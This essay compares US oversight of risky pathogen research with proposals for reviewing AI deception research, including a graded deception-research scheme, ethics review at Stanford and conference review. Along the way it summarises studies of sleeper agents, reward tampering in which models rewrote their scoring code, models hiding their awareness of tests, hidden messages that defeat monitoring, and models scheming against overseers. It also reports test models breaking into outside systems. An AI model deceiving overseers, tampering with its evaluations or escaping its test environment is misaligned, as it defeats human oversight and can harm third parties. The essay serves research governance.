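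The government has said that it wants to close the gap. The executive order of May 2025 called for a strategy, within 180 days, on research without federal funding. The government missed the deadline of 1 November 2025, as the Heritage Foundation complained in *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*. In its July 2026 policy, the government left the matter to a working group and conceded that stopping all such research in the United States would need a new law. NIH has also drafted a broader biosafety policy that would cover privately funded work, but only at institutions that receive some NIH money. The comment period for its *Request for Comment* (2026) closed on 19 October.

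One part of the US system already applies regardless of who funds the research. A 2002 law requires anyone who holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins to register with the Federal Select Agent Program. In 2023, 226 organisations and 8,599 people were registered. Breaking the program's rules can lead to fines. Registration works because the pathogens are physical and few laboratories have them. An equivalent program for open-weight models would have to register everyone who had downloaded one.

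### The dispute over the new policy

ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, argues that the earlier rules were complicated and subjective, and that nobody was clearly accountable for mistakes. Its summary of the new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), has the same title as the policy itself. The policy sets a single standard, and the researcher, the institution and the funder must each confirm that a project meets it. ASPR expects a board that reports publicly to restore trust in research. It says the policy is not meant to impede basic research and does not prohibit developing essential medical products. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya argued in an opinion article, quoted by Nextgov, that some research is too risky to pursue.

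The argument about accountability is fairly strong. Under the 2017 framework, NIH decided which of its own projects the department should examine, and an applicant who described a project misleadingly risked less. The claim that the policy sets a single clear standard is less convincing. Whether the government bans, reviews or ignores a project depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" and a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy gives no numbers or example projects to distinguish them.

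Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for over a decade, also worries that agencies could implement the policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that the policy seems intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases. ASM objected that the categories are so broad that shutting down the research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

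Gronvall's charge about intentions is hard to prove, but the tuberculosis suspensions support the complaint that the policy is too broad. Twelve of those awards were suspended over one outcome, resistance to treatment, which the new policy describes in almost the same words. Such projects pose little danger to society, so a sensible board could clear them quickly, but a cautious university might tell its researchers not to propose them, and no one would count the proposals that were never made.

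In January 2026, GAO recommended that HHS publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps researchers had taken to reduce risk, and the number of risky projects it supports. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, and it had not carried out GAO's similar recommendations from 2023. The new board must publish its recommendations every year, leaving out sensitive details. Outsiders will learn much more from those reports if they also include the number of projects that researchers changed or withdrew before the board had to make a recommendation.

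## A proposal to grade deception research like pathogen research

The US rules for risky biology do not cover a language model that hides messages or recognises tests, but a system proposed by three researchers at the University of Idaho might. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) sets out four Deception Research Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens. Biosafety level 1 covers microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, and level 4 covers those that cause life-threatening disease with no available treatment. The biosafety level depends on what the microbe can do, regardless of the scientist's purpose, and determines the laboratory's equipment and working practices.

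Starace and colleagues think motives are an equally poor guide to the danger of AI research, because nobody can check them on a large scale and a published method soon reaches people with different motives. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones (2026) argues similarly about dual-use research in general that focusing on researchers' intentions overlooks harms that arise later, when others reuse their work.

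Biosafety levels mainly govern how labs contain microbes and, as in the bird flu case, do not determine whether researchers should publish their results. Starace and colleagues therefore add publication rules to the four grades. They also want to fill a gap in EU law, which restricts deceptive AI products but exempts research.

### Does the system deceive anyone?

A reviewer begins by asking whether the project involves deception at all. Starace and colleagues take their definition from a 2023 paper by Francis Ward and colleagues. A system $S$ deceives a target $T$ about a claim $\varphi$ if

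1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision or action;
2. $T$ believes $\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is false;
3. $S$ does not believe that $\varphi$ is true.

"Believes" refers only to behaviour here. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though the claim is true and would act differently if it observed that the claim is false.

Suppose a poker program raises on a weak hand and the opponent folds. The claim is "the program has a strong hand". The opponent acts as though the claim is true and would act differently after seeing the cards. The program does not act as though the claim is true, which a researcher can check by dealing the program a strong hand and seeing whether its play changes. The program raised in order to make the opponent fold, so it caused the fold intentionally. If the opponent had been certain to fold anyway, another move would have served the program equally well.

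The definition doesn't require a lie. Starace and Soule built a character for a text-based role-playing game that works out what a player wants and then gives misleading advice. About 96% of the character's successful deception relied on true but misleading statements, so a fact-checker would miss nearly all of it. The definition excludes honest errors, such as a chatbot inventing a reference by mistake. It also excludes persuasion, as long as the system acts as though its own message is true.

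Although the level ignores a researcher's motives, this entry test depends on what the designers built the system to do. That is clear enough for a poker program, but less so for a neural network whose behaviour nobody specified. Meta wanted Cicero, an AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, to be largely honest, and trained it on truthful messages. But Cicero filtered out messages that would reveal its hostile plans, so it misled other players. Starace and colleagues count it as deceptive, and admit that a reviewer applying their scheme at the start of the project would not have flagged it.

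### Five scores, and the highest decides

If the project passes the entry test, the reviewer imagines someone misusing it and scores the result from 1 to 4 on five dimensions. One dimension is the number of ethical principles the misuse would violate. The principles come from AI4People, a 2018 framework: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, justice, and "explicability", which means people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it.

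| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | none, or minimal effect | one or two partly compromised | several compromised | all five compromised or undermined |
| Severity | inconvenience at most | moderate, recoverable harm | significant, possibly lasting harm | critical or cascading harm |
| Reversibility | immediate correction | correction takes effort | difficult to reverse | irreversible |
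| Scale | one person | one person to a small group | a community or platform | society, or many platforms |
| Vulnerability | general population, no targeting | general population, limited setting | possible effect on vulnerable people | deliberate exploitation of vulnerable people |

The highest of the five scores sets the level, so one severe problem is enough to raise it even if the other four scores are low. Each level adds safeguards to those of the levels below it.

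- **Level 1.** Researchers get ordinary ethics approval, document how the deception works and disclose it when they publish.
- **Level 2.** They keep the code in a separate repository that logs access, leave sensitive methods out of the public version, describe the implementation only in general terms and discuss possible misuse.
- **Level 3.** They register the project with their institution, name someone who is responsible for it, and set limits on the system's behaviour that stop the experiment automatically. Outsiders review the work before publication. The researchers must also develop ways to detect and counter the deception they create, and publish these whenever they disclose the deceptive capability.
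- **Level 4.** Only named and vetted people see the full method. The researchers notify the government, pay for an outside security audit, remove critical details from the paper and watch for misuse afterwards.

The duty to develop detectors is the most original part of the scheme, but it may be impossible to fulfil. Starace and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to remove some kinds of trained deception. They set no standard for detectors at level 3, and at level 4 they require a "minimum efficacy" threshold but don't specify it.

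A strict threshold could suppress useful bad news. At level 4, Donnelly and colleagues might have had to withhold the finding that none of the detectors they tried on their test-marking Qwen model was reliable.

### How eight published studies scored

Starace and colleagues applied the scheme to eight studies that other researchers had already published.

| Study | Principles | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Vulnerability | Level |
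|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role games | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Liar's Poker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Werewolf, a party game | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Diplomacy (Cicero) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sleeper agents | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden lobbying | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Reward tampering | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In the emergent misalignment study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also behaved badly in unrelated conversations. In the sleeper-agents study, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well or badly depending on a cue in the prompt, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Carson Denison and colleagues studied reward tampering by training models on increasingly serious ways of gaming their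 evaluations, and found that the models sometimes went on to rewrite the code that scored them. The lobbying system, by Atharvan Dogra and colleagues, drafts amendments to real US bills that secretly benefit a company, and rewords them until another model has trouble identifying the company.

The scores for emergent misalignment average exactly 2, which would have put that study at level 2 alongside the Werewolf player. Starace and colleagues call this indefensible, since a model that secretly sabotages its users' code is worse than one that bluffs in a game. Their objection is reasonable, but their classification then depends on whether failing to do good counts as a violation. They count it as one of three violated principles because the insecure code benefits nobody. A scorer who counted only active violations would find two, which could mean a score of 2, and the project would then need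 neither an outside reviewer nor a detector.

The scores also depend on which misuse the scorer imagines. Emergent misalignment got 1 for scale because each victim would have to use the altered model individually. Sleeper agents got 3 because a company might build one into a platform without knowing it. But both involve models that write insecure code, and an attacker could build either kind into a popular service.

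Taking the highest score also biases mistakes upwards. Suppose a project deserves a 2 on each of the five dimensions, and the scorer has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each. If the mistakes are independent, the project ends up at level 3 with probability $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. The project would end up too low only if the scorer marked it down on all five. Starace and colleagues deliberately chose a cautious rule, and say that only a larger set of cases could show whether it exaggerates risks.

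Two of the scheme's authors scored the studies separately and compared their results, but they published no figures on how often they agreed. Four of the eight studies each received the same score on all five dimensions, as did Starace and Soule's own deceptive game character, at level 2. Starace and colleagues take this uniformity as a sign that the level is stable. It could equally mean that the evaluators formed one overall impression of each case and scored every dimension to match. The dimensions also overlap, since a deception that works in the real world tends to score higher on severity, reversibility and scale.

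In borderline cases, both evaluators ended up using a criterion that was not in the scheme, which one called "transferability" and the other "probability of real-world harm". Starace and colleagues turned it into an informal tie-breaker based on whether the deception works on real-world material or only in an artificial setting. This is sensible, but the severity score deliberately ignores probability, and the evaluators seem to have felt the need for it.

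A more awkward problem is that the written descriptions of the levels sometimes disagree with the scores. Level 4 is for systems designed or optimised to evade detection. That describes sleeper agents rather well, but their highest score is 3. Level 1 includes "laboratory demonstrations of deceptive behavior under fully controlled conditions", which could describe the study of reward tampering, now at level 4. A researcher who wanted a particular level could often find wording to support it.

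### Self-prediction, test recognition and hidden messages

Starace and colleagues did not classify any experiments on self-prediction, test recognition or hidden messages, so the classifications that follow are illustrative.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour is not deception, because a wrong prediction is a mistake rather than an attempt to mislead. Binder and colleagues' experiments therefore fall outside the scheme, as does the training that taught small models to find an altered sentence. Shenoy and colleagues' auditing project falls partly within it. Their adapter makes a model describe its own habits, which is roughly the opposite of deception, but some of the models in the project had learned to hide or misstate things.

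People worry about self-prediction because a model might one day use it to deceive, but the scheme gives no level to an ability that becomes deceptive only in combination with others. For example, Starace and Soule first built a module that identified game players' motivations with 98% to 100% accuracy, and then a game character that used the module's profiles to mislead. They scored the whole programme at level 2. If a different team had published the profiling module alone, it would have had no level.

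A model trained to recognise tests is a borderline case. Recognition alone misleads nobody, but Donnelly and colleagues also trained their model to leave tests out of its reasoning, so an overseer who read the reasoning might wrongly conclude that the model hadn't noticed the test. Starace and colleagues' definition covers strategic omission, and this omission was one of the training's aims. However, anyone who knows the code can tell from the model's symbol what it has recognised.

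If the model does count as deceptive, its level again depends on what misuse the scorer imagines. A scorer who considered only this Qwen model, including its symbol, might score it 2-2-2-1-1, which is level 2. Another might imagine a company unknowingly releasing a powerful model that conceals its awareness of tests, and score it 3-3-3-3-2, which is level 3. There would be much less doubt about a model that also behaved better whenever it recognised a test, because it would be a sleeper agent with a different cue.

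Steganography meets the definition more easily. An overseer falsely believes that a text is an ordinary letter, and the technique is meant to produce that belief. The written description points to level 4, because hiding a message means evading detection. The scores might also reach 4. Starace and colleagues gave reward tampering a 4 for reversibility because it corrupts the means by which developers would notice and correct a fault, and hidden messages could defeat monitoring similarly. But the description would also put a tiny model that hides one word in a poem at level 4, unless the scorer treated it as a controlled demonstration and put it at level 1. And a developer who hides a watermark in a model's text and tells users it is there isn't deceiving them.

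Not every deceptive project is dangerous, and the scheme would miss dangerous projects that involve no deception. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned a version of gpt-oss to help attackers. That model deceives nobody when it gives them correct instructions, so the experiment would get no level. A funder who adopted the scheme would still need a separate procedure for most of the dangerous capabilities that people worry about.

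### Marginal risk, cost and enforcement

None of the five scores measures marginal risk. A team that repeated the published sleeper-agents experiment would get level 3 again, although the repeat would add almost nothing to what people could already do. The base model's capability has no separate score either, which is surprising because Starace and colleagues argue that deception becomes more common as models improve. They recognise that a project's level may need to rise as technology changes, but don't say who should reassess it or when.

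The scheme also leaves out the benefits of research, which reviewers in the US system for pathogens have to weigh against the risks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that reviewers of AI-assisted biology consider a model's capabilities, its intended uses and any safer alternatives before the work begins, and keep reviewing the work once it is under way. The question about alternatives would be worth adding to the scheme, since an experimenter can often replace a dangerous behaviour with a harmless one. For example, a researcher testing whether monitors would catch an AI planting a backdoor could train it to insert a bug that only deletes one particular file.

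Reviewers with limited time may also want to focus on the largest dangers. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* argues that testers should prioritize capabilities that could harm the public on a large scale, for instance by starting a pandemic. Under Starace and colleagues' rule, a chatbot that tricks elderly people one at a time goes to level 4 because it scores 4 for vulnerability, however few people it could reach. That may be right, but it would mean notifying the government even about a local fraud.

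Starace and colleagues do not estimate the cost of their safeguards. At level 3, the reports, outside review and work on a detector could easily cost more than an experiment that needs a few hundred dollars of data and computing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that outside groups can build model organisms to check the safety methods companies use internally, and cites a survey that found too little research of this kind. Costly safeguards could reduce the amount of this research further.

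Nobody enforces the scheme, which Starace and colleagues offer for voluntary use in the hope that ethics boards, conferences and funders will adopt it. They suggest that authors classify their own conference papers, which is odd because they distrust authors' accounts of their motives. They require researchers at level 4 to notify the government, but don't say what an agency should do with the notification. At level 3, researchers must be able to delete a trained model "from all authorized locations", but this would not remove a copy that a stranger has downloaded.

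The easier parts of the proposal could still be useful on their own. Logging access and keeping sensitive data out of the public code take little effort, and a researcher who works through the five dimensions before training may notice a danger while the experiment is still easy to redesign.

### Is it gain-of-function research?

AI safety researchers have already made the comparison with biology. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 overview, lists "gain of function experiments" among the field's methods, meaning demonstrations and toy models of misbehaviour. The term was already imprecise in biology. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes gain of function as a common technique with mostly benign uses. Fine-tuning is also common and mostly benign.

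The justifications for deception research and gain-of-function research are similar. The Conversation's *Gain of function research is more than just tweaking risky viruses* defends the bird flu experiments partly as an aid to surveillance. Hubinger and colleagues' *Model Organisms of Misalignment* defends model organisms as a way to study failures in advance. A later review of that post called this class of experiment "very fruitful" and linked it to the sleeper-agents paper. A critic in the AI safety community observed that supporters of gain-of-function research had used the same arguments. The critic didn't think this refuted the arguments, but expected similar mistakes because too few researchers look hard for ways their own plans could fail.

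Critics also distrust researchers' judgement of their own work. People who choose to do a risky experiment are probably less worried about it than their colleagues, and become attached to it. Some defenders of the experiments support outside oversight for this reason. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) discussed OpenAI's plan to train misaligned models deliberately and check that its methods detected them. Mowshowitz thought this would be fine with harmless models, but feared that researchers would not know for certain when they had moved on to dangerous ones.

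The New Atlantis argues that virologists lost the public's trust because they treated the risks they imposed on the public as a technical matter, when they should have answered to the public for them. Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, applies the comparison with virology to AI companies in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He opposes anything as drastic as the ban on gain-of-function funding, and mainly wants companies to have to report incidents.

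Releasing either a pathogen or an altered model is also irreversible, and AI may be the worse case. An altered model can get out without a laboratory accident, because the researcher may upload it.

Defenders reply that a weak model cannot cause an accident like an outbreak. An escaped flu virus can spread from one person to thousands without anybody's help, while a small language model does nothing until somebody runs it. If researchers train a weak model to outwit an even weaker overseer, losing control of it does not make an AI takeover more likely. The defenders seem to be right about the small models in most of these experiments, though opponents worry about what a misaligned model might do if it did spread.

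The reassuring argument may not stay true. Borelli points to what he calls AI's own "lab leaks". In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models, two of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident is weak evidence about a 1-billion-parameter Llama, since these were advanced models that OpenAI had asked to carry out complex attacks. But it shows that a test can unintentionally cause harm outside the laboratory, so researchers need to check the argument again whenever they move to a more capable model.

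Another reply is that companies are building these abilities anyway, whereas a virologist who makes a new pathogen may create a danger that would otherwise never have existed. One defender argued that if giant companies were already making deadly pathogens and putting them in the water supply, it would make sense to make some in the laboratory and look for countermeasures. Starace and colleagues similarly conclude that restricting research would only leave people less prepared. They cite experiments in which five models from different families schemed against their overseers, although nobody had trained them to.

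This distinction from biology is weaker than it looks. Supporters of the bird flu papers also said that the danger was coming anyway, because each of Fouchier's mutations had already appeared in the wild. Making a dangerous method available two years early does harm even if somebody would eventually have found it. Seeing an ability in some tests of commercial models is also different from having a published recipe for producing it reliably.

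The reply is best used to sort experiments by how likely models are to develop the trait without being trained to. Some defenders of model organisms agree that nobody should train a model to be cruel to test a cruelty detector, because they don't expect AI to become cruel by default. Teaching an open model to recognise exam questions is easy to defend, since open models already do it. There is much less evidence that models would learn by themselves to hide messages reliably, so a researcher would need a stronger justification for training that ability.

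Some defenders also accept that fine-tuning a model to see how close it is to a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, carries real risk. They would weigh the risks against the benefits and often go ahead, because otherwise people might use a model for years without anyone having checked.

The remaining difference is that copying a model doesn't require a laboratory, so rules borrowed from biology could restrict only careful universities. But the ease of copying is also a reason to review the work before release, even if nobody can control what happens afterward.

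Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2024), in *Dual use concerns of generative AI and large language models*, want to extend biology's framework for dual-use research of concern to language models, though they acknowledge that it has had drawbacks as well as advantages. In a 2023 draft, they noted that "dual use" can mean either technology with both civilian and military uses or beneficial research that yields knowledge somebody could misuse. They found plenty of discussion of AI in the military sense but very little about misusable knowledge from language-model research, which is the sense that matters for a fine-tuning experiment.

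On balance, AI research would do well to copy biology's practice of getting a second opinion, but not its approach to containment. Enthusiasm distorts the judgement of AI researchers and virologists alike, and neither group can take back what it releases. But a small altered model does not need the equivalent of a sealed laboratory, and a large one that anyone can download could not be contained that way.

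### Earlier review without levels

Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, instead wants researchers to consider misuse early, because AI is hard to govern once it exists. Brenneis proposes checklists, pre-registration (recording the plan before the work starts), self-governance by scientists, and ethics committees like those in medicine but with procedures suited to AI.

This approach could cover self-prediction, test recognition and the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss because it does not depend on a definition of deception. A registered plan would also help when an experiment surprises the researchers. If Donnelly and colleagues had recorded what they expected their model to do, its unplanned reasoning about concealing information would have been an obvious reason to return to a committee.

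A researcher can fill in a checklist without much thought. In a survey of language technology researchers, most respondents said they did not spend much time considering misuse, and their institutions' support was often inadequate. A committee could help with both problems if it had members who understood fine-tuning.

Germany has committees for ethics in security-relevant research, and *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research*, by Heinrichs, Ergin Aslan, Brenneis and colleagues, provides guidance for them. Such a committee could use Starace and colleagues' questions about severity, reversibility and scale. It would need to add questions they leave out, about the base model, the expected benefit and what anyone could already do. It would not have to let the highest score decide the outcome.

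## Ethics review by a university funder and by conferences

American universities that study people have ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), which must approve the research before it starts. Most fine-tuning projects never reach an IRB, and if one did, the board would have to ignore the main danger. Stanford University has tried to fill this gap with ethics review when researchers apply for funding, and AI conferences have tried to do so when researchers submit a finished paper.

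### What human-subjects boards leave out

IRBs follow the Common Rule, a federal regulation that covers research a federal agency conducts or supports (HHS, *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018). It defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with them or by using private information that identifies them. Donnelly and colleagues trained their test-marking Qwen model on machine-written documents, which involve no human subjects. A team that paid biologists to sit a test for comparison with its model might need approval for that part, but the board would check the biologists' consent and would not review the model.

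Even when a project does have human subjects, the board considers only some of its risks. Under US federal regulations (eCFR, *Criteria for IRB approval of research*), a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", though it may count the importance of that knowledge as a benefit. In *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, objected to counting a project's benefits to society as a whole but not the corresponding harms.

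In *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, Elisa Hurley, executive director of the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R, gives the example of researchers who claimed in 2017 to have built software that recognised people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Critics feared that repressive governments would use it. A board following the rule could count the new knowledge in the study's favour but could not count the possible misuse against it.

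The limit exists because almost any research could eventually harm somebody, and a board free to speculate about such harm could block whatever it disliked. Even Stanford's reformers, on the university's *Ethics & Society Review* page, say the worry about overreach is not unreasonable. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* urges boards to reduce risks to people whom a study endangers but who aren't its subjects. This advice isn't law, and it would be hard to apply to an unknown overseer whom some later model might mislead.

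SACHRP also doubted that individual universities should handle the wider harms of AI, because each would set its own standard. It wanted the health department to consider harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund.

### Stanford makes the money wait

A group at Stanford had already started something similar in 2020. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) agreed to withhold grants to Stanford researchers until each project had been through an Ethics and Society Review. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the scheme they designed and its first year.

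In a short statement attached to their proposal, applicants describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then name the principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. Bernstein and colleagues added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

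HAI judges scientific merit first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund to a faculty panel for ethics review. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from the project's field and one from a different discipline. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. Low-concern projects pass with the comments attached. Researchers on the other projects have to reply, and the exchange continues until the panel is satisfied or, as a last resort, advises against funding. HAI makes the final decision. Stanford now says the feedback takes one to two weeks.

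In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, three of them more than once. In the end it supported all 41, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

The panel was better at spotting risks than at suggesting ways to reduce them. It raised a risk that the applicants had missed in 26 of the 35 seed projects, but suggested specific ways to reduce one in only six. One researcher complained that the panel hadn't helped with the hard part, which was working out how much a given concern mattered.

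The panel also heard an argument from marginal risk. One team wanted to build models that interpret satellite and other remote-sensing data for environmental work, and recognised that authoritarian governments might use them for surveillance. The team argued that the project would add little because such governments could already collect the data they needed. Panel members pointed out that this relied on an assumption about what malicious users would find attractive, but they approved the project without requiring the team to respond.

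In a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government funder of research, the scheme's organisers said they had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than \$67 million (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse came up in 61% of HAI's projects, second only to bias. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still requires a one-page statement from every applicant for its roughly 25 grants of up to \$75,000.

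One project in the letter comes fairly close to dangerous-capability research. A team proposed software to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised from the examples in the statement's instructions that somebody could use it to *find* toxic chemicals. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought these measures were not enough for a tool so attractive to malicious users. The team consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel's organisers then began developing a framework for addressing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

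### Did the review change the research?

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. All 23 were willing to go through the review again, though more than a third of those whose proposals had passed the first time would do so only if required. Of all who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be from 37% to 77%.

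The interviews suggest a more modest effect. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change to their project. In the most striking case, an engineer planning a system to monitor well-being in buildings was considering making privacy the main research question. Six others had barely started and expected the review to affect their work later. Five said it had changed nothing. The last thought it might have changed something, but the panel's comments were about data collection, which was already finished.

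These are self-reports from researchers who had just received money through the scheme, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review. Still, a researcher who rewrites the main question after a few pages of comments has gained a lot for very little effort.

### A statement for a fine-tuning project

Stanford's two-part statement would suit a fine-tuning project well because it connects each risk to a design decision. With the test-marking Qwen model, the risk is that somebody repeats the training without the symbol and gets a model that conceals its awareness of tests. A reasonable principle would be that a model trained to hide something should carry a signal its overseers can read. The symbol already provides that signal, so the researchers could have written a good statement without changing the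 experiment.

A panel could then ask harder questions, such as whether the team could use a smaller base model to answer the same research question. It could also ask who will receive the training documents, whether anyone else needs them, and what the team will do if the training has effects that nobody planned, as the Qwen training did. Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for funded researchers to report each year on how their projects had changed. For an experiment that takes weeks, a promise to report unexpected effects before publication would work better.

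A delay of one or two weeks would be tolerable, because the researchers are waiting for their grant anyway. Finding suitable reviewers might be harder. Stanford's panel has included philosophers, sociologists, historians and doctors as well as computer scientists, which is a sensible mixture for reviewing a medical tool that might treat some patients unfairly. A panel reviewing research on hidden messages would also need someone who had fine-tuned a model and knew what was already public. Without that person, the panel could easily approve a dangerous dataset or delay a team for repeating a well-known result.

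The larger weakness is that only researchers who apply for the funding have to go through the review. Bernstein and colleagues rely on this when they answer the objection that the review threatens academic freedom, since researchers can always look for funding elsewhere. But a fine-tuning project can require so little money that one person can pay for it. The documents and computing for the first stage of the Qwen training cost less than \$500, while an HAI seed grant can be worth 150 times that. A professor who dislikes the panel's questions can pay for such a run from another budget, and the panel doesn't review hobbyists who pay for their own.

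Other funders could narrow the gap. The British government's Alignment Project, which paid for the Qwen experiment, could ask its applicants for a similar statement. Big public funders already ask about a project's effects on society, but Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) found in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the wording tends to focus on public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention harm. Stanford's organisers suggested in their letter that the NSF add a question about harm and recruit reviewers who can judge the answers. That would reach many more projects than a single university can, and it probably wouldn't require a separate panel.

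### Impact statements, checklists and ethics reviewers

Conferences can reach researchers who paid for their own experiments, if they want to publish. In machine learning, a paper at a leading conference matters about as much as a journal article does in biology. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement on the work's broader impact, including possible harm. The following year it replaced the statement with a checklist and issued new ethics guidelines. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the ethics review that year led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection.

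NeurIPS now requires every paper to include a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society, and it rejects papers without one before review. An author can satisfy this rule by answering every question, whatever the answers are.

Ethics reviewers come in later and see only some of the papers. The NeurIPS (2026) call for ethics reviewers describes a second round of review, used mainly when the programme committee has spotted a possible problem. The ethics reviewers describe the risks and suggest changes to the authors. The process isn't meant to punish, and the committee rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

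The system depends on an ordinary reviewer noticing the problem. Reviewers are mostly volunteers chosen for their technical knowledge, and they may not see an ethical issue in a paper about predicting a model's own answers. If none of them flags it, only the paper's authors will have reviewed its ethics.

### What happens after a reviewer objects

Nishi and colleagues tested whether flagging a paper for ethics review changes anything. They used ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, because it publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. Reviewers there can flag a paper by ticking a box. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, with the yearly number rising from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They then searched for later versions of the rejected and withdrawn ones, and matched 446 by hand.

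| What the authors changed about the flagged concern | Papers |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the researchers could see | 217 |
| Mainly how they discussed it | 153 |
| Procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 |
| Methods, such as data or experiments | 5 |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 |

In 83% of cases, the authors had changed nothing relevant or had mainly changed the wording. Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers, which suggest why. In these, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so an author who moves to another conference may well get a panel that doesn't mention it.

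The 83% figure needs careful interpretation because some flags may have been mistaken, and some authors were already doing what the reviewer wanted. Nishi and colleagues would also have missed anyone who dropped a project because of a flag. They don't report how often authors ignore *technical* criticism when they resubmit, which would be a useful comparison. One author they interviewed called review a "coin flip", and someone who thinks that is unlikely to redesign an experiment over a single comment. Only three of the 25 authors they invited agreed to talk, so the interviews are weak evidence about researchers in general.

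Most of these flags did not concern dangerous capabilities. They included complaints about privacy, unfairness and research practice, which researchers can often fix by removing names from a dataset or asking for consent. Researchers who have trained a model to hide its awareness of tests can't fix the problem that way, because the ability is their finding, so they can only decide what to release.

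Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a paper to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially, so that an independent ethics reviewer can check whether the problem remains. They also suggest that conferences require an ethics submission before the full paper, while the authors can still change the experiment. This could help with projects like the Qwen one, but researchers who plan, run and submit their work within three months will see the early submission as a formality.

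### Naming the danger and publishing anyway

Research on AI agents that hack into computers shows what authors tend to do when the possible misuse is obvious. These agents use a language model to choose and carry out each step of an attack. Like a fine-tuned adapter, they are easy to copy, and a stranger can direct them at a new target. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) recorded what authors said about ethics in 54 papers presenting such agents.

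To assemble the sample, Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of mostly peer-reviewed research, and kept 35 of the 215 results. Because many papers in this field exist only as preprints, they also went through 186 papers that cite either of two early and influential ones, and kept 19 more. Every paper had to present an agent that carries out attacks itself and report a trial of it. They left out benchmarks and studies that only measure what a model can do. Happe and Cito build such agents themselves and wrote one of the two influential papers, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the field.

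Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) acknowledged that somebody could misuse the agent, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. This meant limiting access to the agent for security reasons, reporting a weakness to the company concerned, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

That standard is demanding because most of the agents use well-known attacks, so there is no new weakness to report, and ordinary advice about securing a network is often the right advice. Happe and Cito also give a count that includes such advice, which raises the share to a third. Their most generous count assumes that everyone who said nothing about releasing code had withheld it for safety, which puts the share who took some countermeasure at 70%. But the same count treats anyone who protected their own laboratory as having recognised the danger, which raises recognition to 96%, so a gap remains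 between recognising the danger and taking countermeasures.

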